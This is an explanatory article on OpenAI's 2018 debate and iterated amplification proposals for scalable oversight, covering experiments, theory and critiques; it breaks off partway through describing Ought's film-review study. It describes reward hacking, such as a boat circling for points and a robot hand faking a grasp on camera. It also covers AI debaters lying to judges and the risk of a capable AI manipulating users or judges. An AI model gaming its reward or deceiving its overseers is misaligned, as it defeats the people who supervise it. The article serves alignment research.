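# OpenAI's 2018 posts on AI safety via debate and iterated amplification

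## The problem both posts addressed: supervising work that people cannot check

Debate and iterated amplification are proposed methods for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor judge. OpenAI published both in 2018, each in a research paper and a shorter blog post. In debate, two AIs argue over a question and a person decides which of them won. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of the AI being trained, and the AI then learns to give such answers by itself. Both are forms of what researchers now call scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably check unaided.

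Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published the debate paper, *AI safety via debate*, on 2 May 2018. OpenAI's post of the same name, by Amodei and Irving, followed on 3 May. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei published the amplification paper, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, on 19 October. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, by Christiano and Amodei, followed on 22 October.

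Amplification is the older idea, although OpenAI published its paper on debate first. Irving and colleagues wrote that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", and their May paper cites an amplification manuscript as under review. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving described amplification as the first of OpenAI's techniques for supervising very strong systems and debate as a version of it.

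### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning system can improve only with feedback on how well it is doing, which Christiano and Amodei called a training signal. In supervised learning, the signal consists of labels. The system guesses what a photograph shows, for example, and compares its guess with the label, which gives the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the signal is a reward, a number that goes up when the system's actions turn out well. Theorists usually assume the signal is available and study how best to learn from it, but in practice it has to come from somewhere. In OpenAI's October post, Christiano and Amodei sorted tasks by what can produce the signal.

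A program can score some tasks, for instance by adding up the points in a game of Go or checking whether a list of numbers is in order. Most real tasks have no such program, but often a person can do the task for the system to copy, as with labelling images, or can watch the system's attempt and judge it. For some tasks, a person can do neither. Christiano and Amodei's examples were designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large network of computers. Amodei and Irving had used similar examples in OpenAI's May post: an agent working in computer security, or one coordinating a large set of industrial robots. Such an agent takes in a huge amount of data that isn't visual, so a supervisor cannot simply look at what it is doing.

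Christiano and colleagues gave an example for each combination of signal and learning method:

| | A program supplies the signal | A person supplies the signal | Beyond both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

According to OpenAI, most machine learning in 2018 was either supervised learning from human labels or reinforcement learning from a scripted reward. Researchers had begun to explore reinforcement learning from human judgments, but OpenAI knew of no general method for training systems on work that people cannot check.

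The long-term results of a decision arrive too slowly to use for training an AI. A government can judge an economic policy by growth over several years, and a city can learn from the long-term health of its transit systems, but Christiano and colleagues noted that each new data point about transit would come with a ten-year delay. Developers could instead train the AI to imitate human opinions about transit designs, but it would then inherit any flaws in those opinions.

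### What happens when a proxy stands in for the goal

Developers usually choose something easy to measure that tends to go along with what they want. This approach failed at OpenAI on a task that any person could have judged. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Amodei described an AI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the AI found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet the AI scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

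Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the training signal instead of doing the task well. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A boat going in circles is easy to spot, but Christiano and colleagues worried about reward hacking that would be hard to notice. Suppose that developers want an AI to bring long-term benefit to society, which nobody can measure, so they use the satisfaction that users report as a substitute. Reported satisfaction may track long-term benefit well enough at first. But an AI that strongly optimizes for it may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings, and developers could not detect this from the ratings.

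### Learning from human preferences

By 2017 OpenAI had partly remedied this by learning the goal from people's choices instead of using a hand-written score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a method with three processes that run side by side. An AI controls a simulated robot or plays an Atari game. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to score any piece of behaviour, and the AI adjusts itself to earn higher scores. The person continues to compare new clips as the AI learns.

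A standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the numbers with the choices. If the predicted rewards over clip A add up to R(A), and those over clip B to R(B), the probability that the person prefers A is

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. To allow for human error, the researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time.

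The predictor almost always stands in for the person, so people had to give feedback on less than 1 percent of the AI's interactions with its environment. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray reported that a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. A reward function they had spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward, though the results with human feedback come from a single run per task.

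With this method, people can teach a robot a backflip that they couldn't demonstrate. Hardly anyone could control the robot's joints through a flip, so the robot has nothing to copy, but almost anyone can recognize one. Irving made the same point in the Future of Life Institute interview, saying that he is bad at gymnastics but can still tell, with some confidence, when a gymnast has done well.

Training then depends on how well people can judge what they see. In one experiment, people watched videos of a robot trying to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. People approved, so the predictor learned to reward the pose, and the robot had no reason to grasp anything. Adding thick white lines to the scene solved that particular problem by making depth easier to judge. A related failure occurred in Pong when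 all the comparisons came from the start of training. The predictor captured only part of the goal, and the AI sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training guards against this.

Both repairs work only if somebody can see that the behaviour is bad. With a robot hand, another camera angle is enough. With a plan for defending ten thousand computers, a supervisor may have no way to see the flaw, and comparing two such plans would teach the AI which one looks better to a person who understands neither. Irving described the typical case as an answer that seems plausible but has a hidden flaw. The person would reject the answer at once if somebody pointed out the flaw, but nobody does, so the AI is rewarded for it.

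### Doing, checking and what lies beyond: P, NP and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues compared these levels of difficulty to classes in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Three of these classes are relevant here.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial, such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of deciding whether two numbers have a common factor. Euclid's method needs at most about five divisions for each decimal digit, so two hundred-digit numbers take at most around 500. Trying every possible divisor would take a number of steps proportional to the number itself, which is too many for any computer to finish.

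NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof is to find. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow imagines being asked to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But given a list of 300 names, a computer can check all 44,850 pairs in an instant. Theorists conjecture that some problems in NP lie outside P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, but the question was still open in December 2026.

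In the analogy, a person's own abilities take the place of polynomial time. P corresponds to answers a person can produce, and so to supervised learning from demonstrations. NP corresponds to answers a person can check once someone else has produced them, and so to learning from human preferences, as in the backflip example.

Some questions appear to be harder than that. A person who claims that Facebook contains no group of 300 mutual friends has no short list to offer as proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long it takes. A computer can reuse its memory, so a long computation doesn't necessarily need much of it. To count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ, for example, a program can take an exponential number of steps, testing the numbers one after another, and store little besides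 the current number and the running total. Working out perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is also in PSPACE. The class includes all of NP, and theorists suspect that it is strictly larger, though nobody has proved that either.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei thought that supervision could become harder in a similar way. An answer may have a flaw that the supervisor misses. A second AI can point it out, but its criticism may also be flawed, and a further reply would have to expose that flaw, and so on. They argued that debate and amplification both correspond to PSPACE in theory, with a supervisor who does only polynomial-time work. They called this an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

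### Self-play and expert iteration

Whatever is possible in theory, an AI still has to learn to give better answers than any it has seen. Both proposals borrowed ideas for doing this from programs that had recently taught themselves to play board games.

Self-play means training a system by having it compete against copies of itself. The opponent is always about the right strength, because each side has to improve as the other does. The best-known example in 2018 was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that it began with a neural network that knew nothing about Go and played at random. The program combined this network with a search algorithm that looks ahead through possible moves, and played games against itself. The network then learned to predict the moves chosen and the eventual winner, and the improved network was used in the search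 for the next round. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

The general form of this loop is expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed on the board game Hex. It has two players, a fast one and a slow one. The fast player, or apprentice, is a neural network that picks a move at a glance. The slow player, or expert, is a search that simulates thousands of continuations before it moves. Each round goes as follows:

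1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a collection of positions.
2. The expert works out a good move in each position.
3. A new apprentice learns to imitate the expert's moves.
4. The expert starts using the new apprentice's hunches to decide which lines to search, and becomes stronger.

They measured how much each half contributes. After training on the moves of a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, an apprentice that did not look ahead played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the search used that apprentice as a guide, it won 97 percent of its games against the unguided version. Guidance made the search take about twice as long, but giving the unguided search twice as many simulations raised its win rate only to 56 percent. In each round, an apprentice that learns by imitation can get no better than the expert it copies, so progress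 continues only as long as the expert, with the apprentice's help, plays better than the apprentice does alone.

In Go and Hex the rules settle who has won, and every improvement in the training loop depends on that result. Irving and colleagues described AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, as a case of debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. A novice who could not assess a single move can still count the score at the end. In OpenAI's October post, Christiano and Amodei wrote that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification builds one from scratch. A transit plan has no final score to count, so the training signal has to come from people who cannot judge the whole plan.

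## The May 2018 post: two AIs argue and a person judges

In OpenAI's debate proposal, one AI answers a question and another can win a reward by exposing what is wrong with the answer. Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version in five steps:

1. Two AIs see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The AIs take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
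4. A judge, who is a person, reads the exchange and decides which AI won.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, so each AI tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the AI that said the most useful true thing. One model can argue both sides through self-play. People don't have time to judge every debate, so a reward predictor like the one OpenAI used for the backflip can learn to imitate the judge and decide most of them. After training, the AI can stop at step 2 and just give its answer.

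The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a lying AI will tend to lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training will push both sides towards honesty. Irving and colleagues hoped that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, both AIs would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They expected that whether the claim holds would depend on the setting, and said only experiments could show where it does. Neither AI has to defend an assigned side, as a lawyer in court does, so the rules don't force either one to lie.

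### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues called the AIs Alice and Bob and had them debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind again and resigns. The debate can't stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before remembering the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

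The judge sees only part of the comparison between Bali and Alaska. For example, neither AI mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather in February. The complete case for an answer is a tree of statements, each with many possible replies. With ten options at each turn, a debate of six statements could go a million different ways, and the judge reads only one.

That single path is good evidence if the debaters are strong. Bob attacks Alice's answer where he thinks it is weakest, so if she can defend it there, his other objections would probably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who doesn't understand the moves can watch one game between two Go professionals and reasonably guess who is better. But if Bob overlooks the best objection, the judge learns little from Alice's win.

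For this to work, Bob must be able to win by refuting just one of Alice's points, whereas a team in competitive debating loses credit if it leaves any of its opponents' points unanswered. An AI must also lose if it changes its answer partway through. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii after Bob suggests Bali, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

Gordon Worley (2018), in *Thoughts on AI safety via debate*, called this a critical deficiency, because one of the debaters has found a better answer and the rules prevent it from switching. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they were interested in how the AIs would play at the end of training. By then, an AI that kept losing with Alaska should have learned to open with Hawaii.

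### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealized debate. They replaced the person with a program H that runs in polynomial time, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. By itself, H can answer questions in P. If Alice may make one statement x to help it, H can settle questions in NP, since x can be a proof for H to check. If Bob may then reply with a statement y, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. She wins if

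there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question and 1 means that H accepts her answer. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition. The theorem concerns debates in which the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in such a debate gives the right answer.

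The proof uses a textbook result that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent condition of this alternating form. The result holds because a dispute over a long computation can be halved repeatedly. However long a PSPACE computation runs, the contents of its memory are always short enough to write down, so Alice can state what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point. If her final result is wrong, one of the halves must contain an error, and Bob says which. Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and the process repeats. After n rounds, a dispute over 2ⁿ steps has shrunk to a single step, which the judge can check.

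The paper applies the same method to counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are really 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob challenges the half where her count is wrong:

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's count for each half | True count for each half | Bob challenges |
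|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge now only has to check whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the false count somewhere else, but her two numbers must always add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong whenever the total is wrong. If she had started with the correct total, 6, she could have given true counts in every round, and Bob would have had no winning challenge. The judge does a few additions and checks whether one number is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round, so thirty rounds are enough for numbers up to about a billion.

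Alice and Bob have a much harder job, because Bob must know the true count for each half, and no existing computer could work that out for very large ranges. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. Real debaters may face an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing an error that neither of them can find. Later research found that this is a serious problem.

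Halving also fails for processes that involve chance. Alice could describe a thousand coin tosses that all come up heads. The whole sequence is extremely unlikely, but each toss is plausible, so Bob can't point to a false step. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate such cases. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues did later reduce how much the judge has to read, proving in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that the number of bits the judge must inspect need only grow with the logarithm of the question's size.

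### The experiment with handwritten digits

AI systems in 2018 couldn't argue well enough in ordinary language to test the proposal directly, so OpenAI used images and gave the debaters more information than the judge in place of better reasoning. Both debaters saw a whole picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, while the judge saw only a few pixels.

The judge was a neural network that the researchers had trained to recognize digits from six non-black pixels chosen at random, or from four in another version. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four. The researchers then left it unchanged while two debaters took turns revealing non-black pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them.

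Each debater chose its moves with a tree search that tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate them. The experiment showed what happens when both sides play strongly, but not whether AIs can learn to play this way, because OpenAI did not train the debaters.

In the main version, both debaters named their digits before the first move, and the judge picked whichever of the two it scored higher. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won if any of them succeeded. (They averaged three runs for each lie to reduce the role of luck.) In the other version, the liar named nothing and won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The figures below are averages over who moved first:

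| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names its digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the post, Amodei and Irving reported only the rise in the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The judge working alone had to choose among ten digits, but in these debates it compared its scores for only the two digits the debaters had named, which made the task easier. The debates in which the liar named no digit give a fairer comparison, because the judge still chose among all ten. In those debates, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four, compared with 29.5 and 37 in the main version.

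Irving and colleagues had a good reason to prefer the main version, which is closer to a debate where each side commits to an answer. A liar who has claimed the digit is a 6 can't switch to an 8 when the pixels count against a 6. But the rule didn't entirely favour the honest side, since the liar got to try all nine wrong digits.

The honest debater also did better when it moved second. With four pixels and no named digit, it won 68.4 percent of games moving second but only 51.0 percent moving first, which is barely better than the judge did with random pixels.

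Amodei and Irving suggested that honesty had an advantage because an image usually contains more pixels that support the truth than pixels that support a lie. In one game the image was a 5 and the liar claimed it was a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share, and the honest debater replied with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink. The most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 easily passed for an 8, possibly because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest debater couldn't show a black spot where an 8 would have ink.

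### Cats and dogs

OpenAI also built a website where people could play a similar game in ordinary language. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a third person, the judge, does not. The players can say anything, true or false, and can draw rectangles to show the judge where things are. Each player may reveal one real pixel.

Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another lie to explain this, and eventually they disagree about a particular pixel, which Alice reveals. Although each player can reveal only one pixel, lying about any pixel's colour risks exposure. If Bob lets Alice's description of a pixel stand, he in effect admits it is true.

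When OpenAI's staff tried the game informally, the honest player usually won, but they published no win rates. People find it hard to invent a detailed lie, though an AI might not, so the staff usually had to limit how quickly the judge could ask for information to be fair to the liar. One early player found that a single pixel can't show whether an animal has whiskers, and that a liar can accept the colour of every pixel and dispute only what the colours mean.

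### Limits that the authors conceded

Amodei and Irving called the experiments quite preliminary. They warned that people might be poor judges, even of the simplest facts in dispute, or might believe whatever they want to believe. Psychologists call it belief bias when people judge an argument by their prior beliefs instead of its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may rest on facts that both AIs accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, giving better judges more weight, or teaching people to judge. Researchers were still studying the problem in October 2026, when *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* appeared.

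Judges may also fail to understand the debate. Irving and colleagues imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to one small inference, and the judge checks its logic without knowing what the terms mean. Alice can't reject one line after another, because she has committed to one location for the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looked logical but had a hidden flaw. They thought it would be fine if debate failed on hard questions by producing honest admissions of ignorance, but that successful lies could be disastrous.

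Training is not guaranteed to find optimal play. Self-play had worked for Go, but no theory showed that it would work for debate. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both AIs learn to be honest and then forget how to refute lies. If one of them then goes back to lying, it wins for a while.

Debate also uses more computation than training an AI to answer directly, so developers might prefer a less safe method that uses less. It supplies only a training signal and does not solve distributional shift, in which an AI faces situations unlike those in its training, or adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it.

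### Reception in 2018

In MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* (2018), Vincent Conitzer of Duke University said the work was at an early stage but held promise. Ariel Procaccia of Carnegie Mellon University found the idea interesting but saw a possible contradiction. The AIs may already need a good grasp of human values to debate questions about values in a way that a person can follow, so the approach was arguably "putting the cart before the horse". OpenAI proposed that the AIs learn during training what persuades human judges. But this might also teach them the judges' biases, and Amodei and Irving wanted to test whether biased judges could still produce good behaviour.

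Iyad Rahwan of MIT warned that two AIs could get into a circular argument, and that nobody yet knew how to automate argument in natural language. A limit on the number of statements ends a circular debate but doesn't settle it. Irving and colleagues proposed asking for the judge's opinion at several points, since a judge who keeps changing sides until the end is a sign that the method isn't working. The language problem has since become much less important, and later experiments had language models debate each other.

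The most detailed exchange took place in an online discussion of the paper, where the cryptographer Wei Dai raised several objections and two of the authors replied. One objection concerned the length of debates. The theorem allows statements to grow with the size of the question, but Irving and colleagues wanted short ones for safety, so debates about a novel or a large program might need an impractical number of rounds. If developers also limited the number of rounds, they would favour answers that are easy to defend briefly. An AI writing software might aim for speed, which takes one sentence to demonstrate, instead of good design. Irving agreed that this bias would exist, but said it could also be called a bias towards answers that people can be confident of. He was more concerned with whether the AIs would respond with misleading answers or only with less precise ones, including "I don't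 know".

Wei Dai also thought the rule about refuting a single point would be unfair to arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues had suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent could attack only overconfident claims. But even an honest and well-calibrated Alice will sometimes be overconfident, and Bob can find and attack her worst estimate. Christiano was relatively optimistic that some mechanism could fix this, and suggested training models to predict the outcome of a debate on each subquestion.

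The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently capable AI might talk a judge into doing something dangerous. Its authors thought that a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough to do this, and that Bob could win by pointing out the attempt. Wei Dai asked how anyone could know that Bob would always recognize the attack and warn the judge in time. Christiano replied that he wasn't convinced debate was a defence against this kind of attack. He wrote that short statements help but don't fix the problem, and that the paper's wording was a compromise among its authors.

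In November, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) called the MNIST results promising. It asked for evidence on whether lying is still harder than telling the truth when the judge can't easily check the facts, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

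## The October 2018 post: building answers to hard questions from easier ones

Iterated amplification starts with a question too hard for a person to answer alone. Christiano and colleagues call this person H and the model being trained X. H splits the question into subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H combines the results. X then learns to give the combined answer directly, without H. This makes X a better assistant, so H can answer slightly harder questions in the next round.

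In OpenAI's post, Christiano and Amodei assumed that a person can split a task into clear smaller parts and can do the smallest parts unaided. To defend a computer network, for example, the person might ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. The smallest parts would be jobs like deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

H doesn't have to split the work efficiently. If ten copies of X working together do even 10 percent better than one copy, X has something to learn from. To compare two designs for a transit system, H might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to others about construction, maintenance and how to weigh present costs against future ones. Some of these are questions of value, but nobody has to define a good transit system in advance, because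 X is supposed to learn that from how H weighs the answers.

### The training loop

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then leave the easy parts of harder questions to X, and X learns from H's answers to those harder questions.

A neural network needs far more examples than a person has time to produce, so a second model, H', learns to imitate H. Four processes run side by side:

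1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records each subquestion and final answer that H gives.
2. H' learns to predict these decisions.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give the answers from step 3 directly.

H' learns only how to split questions and combine answers, so it needs much less data than X would need to learn the whole task from labels. H still has to supply new examples throughout training, because X's answers keep changing and H' must predict how H would respond to them.

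If this works, X approximates a huge team of copies of H. With two subquestions per question, ten levels of splitting would need 1,024 copies at the bottom level. X answers without using any such team, and it may have learned a completely different way to solve the problem, perhaps one that treats the problem as a whole. That makes X faster, but nobody can check an answer by reading through the subquestions behind it.

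### A worked example

One of OpenAI's test tasks used permutations, which are rules that send each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. Take this one:

1 → 3 → 4 → 2 → 6 → 5 → 1

Suppose the question is which number comes five steps after 1. H's method is to go half the distance twice, and then one step further if the number of steps is odd:

1. H asks X what comes two steps after 1. X answers 4.
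2. H asks X what comes two steps after 4. X answers 6.
3. H looks up what comes one step after 6, and finds 5.

The answer is 5. H uses the rule σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))) with k = 2, where σᵏ(x) is the number k steps after x.

H can answer questions of two or three steps without X by looking up one step at a time. Once X has learned those answers, H can use them for questions of four to seven steps, then eight to fifteen, and so on. Five levels are enough for the longest questions in the experiment, which had 63 steps.

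Mistakes can build up from one level to the next. Suppose X answers questions about two or three steps correctly 99 percent of the time. A question at the next level needs two of those answers, so H will be right only about 98 percent of the time. If the errors were independent and X copied all of them, accuracy would fall to about 85 percent by the fifth level. X can do better because training tends to smooth out random errors, but it will learn any error that H' and X make consistently. In OpenAI's experiment, the answers that H' and X gave together at each level were slightly less accurate than X's own answers one level down.

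### The five toy tasks

OpenAI used no people in the experiment. A hand-coded program played H, and the researchers chose five tasks that ordinary algorithms can already solve, so they could check the answers:

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
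| Permutation powering | What comes k steps after x? | Go half the distance twice | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0? | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that point | 20,000 |
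| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

X could see the whole permutation or network, but the program could only look up individual facts about it. The same arrangement might let a person supervise answers about a hundred-page design document while reading only short passages.

To find the first step of a shortest path, the program has to compare possible answers as well as split the question into smaller ones. It gets one suggested step from X and a second either from X again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. If both suggestions are real neighbours, the program uses X to estimate how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one. The program therefore relies on X for the same question X is being trained to answer. X's early guesses are poor, but the comparison makes the program's answer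 slightly better than X's guess, and X learns from the improved answer.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, as OpenAI had hoped, even though X had less information to learn from. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, whereas amplification called the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times.

Amplification needed less outside help than supervised learning but used roughly twice as much computation per question. X still trained on an enormous number of answers, which H' and X had to produce. Producing each answer took between three and ten calls to both models, which used about as much computation as training on the answer afterwards.

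The experiment shows that the loop can be stable even though X learns partly from its own answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it gives no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate them if they did. The researchers also chose their training questions so that every subquestion was likely to come up in training. For a real task, developers would have to do the same without knowing in advance everything H might ask.

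### How amplification differs from debate

Counting the primes up to 16 shows how closely the two proposals are related. In the debate between Alice and Bob, the judge never examines the half of the range that Bob doesn't challenge. In amplification, H asks one copy of X about the lower half and another about the upper half, then relies on both answers, adding 4 and 2.

Both proposals correspond to PSPACE, but each resembles a different example that Irving and colleagues gave of a problem in that class. Debate is like perfect play in a game with a limited number of turns, and amplification is like recursion over an enormous tree of subproblems whose depth is limited.

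In practice, the helpers in amplification and debate have different incentives. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that in amplification an independent copy of X answers each subquestion, while in a debate AIs defending a position on the main question give the answers. A copy of X has no reason to slant its answer, but no opponent is looking for mistakes in it, so H has to notice them, for instance by asking the same question in two ways. OpenAI's program returned a question mark when it received inconsistent answers.

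Debate has an advantage when good subquestions are hard to find. In amplification, H has to know what to ask, but a debate judge doesn't because the debaters choose which points to dispute. Christiano and colleagues suggested that a sufficiently capable X could help choose the subquestions, but X would first have to become that capable by answering questions that H had thought of.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

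In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized descriptions of amplification that Christiano had written before OpenAI's paper, and included Christiano's replies.

His main objection was that a system made of well-intentioned parts can still have bad aims. He compared such a system to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols to produce sensible replies. The person couldn't use the room to order a favourite dish, because they don't understand the replies. Similarly, if each worker sees only a small subquestion and nobody understands the resulting plan, the workers' good intentions can't influence it.

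Yudkowsky imagined workers who each have a single day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He thought that, however many there were, they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that depends on calculus, only by carrying out a procedure that none of them understood. He worried that such a procedure might serve any goal.

Christiano agreed that well-intentioned parts aren't enough. He argued that bad aims come from particular kinds of optimization. He wanted to start with weak systems that contain no harmful optimization, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He accepted that amplification would fail if more capable systems couldn't be built this way. He described this as "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

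Human organizations offer some evidence on both sides. Christiano and colleagues noted that organizations often do much better than individuals despite office politics, which copies of X wouldn't have. But people who work together spend a lot of time explaining things to each other, because the solution to a problem in one part of a project often lies in another. For example, a bus route may be slow because of its timetable, and a worker who has seen only the road map can't suggest changing the timetable.

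Yudkowsky also asked what would keep the process on course without an outside measure of success. AlphaGo's search can improve its moves because the rules of Go determine who wins. If a network instead learned to imitate the result of running itself for longer, there would be no check on whether its play was still improving. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He considered that good enough, because he expected people to reach adequate answers eventually.

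Another dispute was about imitation. Yudkowsky was excited by the idea that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy too. An AI trained only on whether its program solves a Rubik's Cube might write one that also does something harmful that nobody tests for, but a perfect imitation of an honest programmer wouldn't. But he doubted that imperfect copies would keep this advantage, and he thought an AI capable of perfect imitation would already be dangerously powerful.

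Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation either. He planned to have a smarter system oversee each weaker one, with some access to the weaker system's internal reasoning, and to use separate methods to prevent rare but disastrous failures. He called both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed. Amplification was only one part of his plan, and the toy experiments did not test the others.

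They also disagreed about speed. Yudkowsky worried that one version of the scheme would run a million times slower than an ordinary AI. Christiano replied that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. The twofold slowdown in OpenAI's experiment is well below that, though the tasks had very simple decompositions.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought (2020), a research organization that studied decomposition, tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

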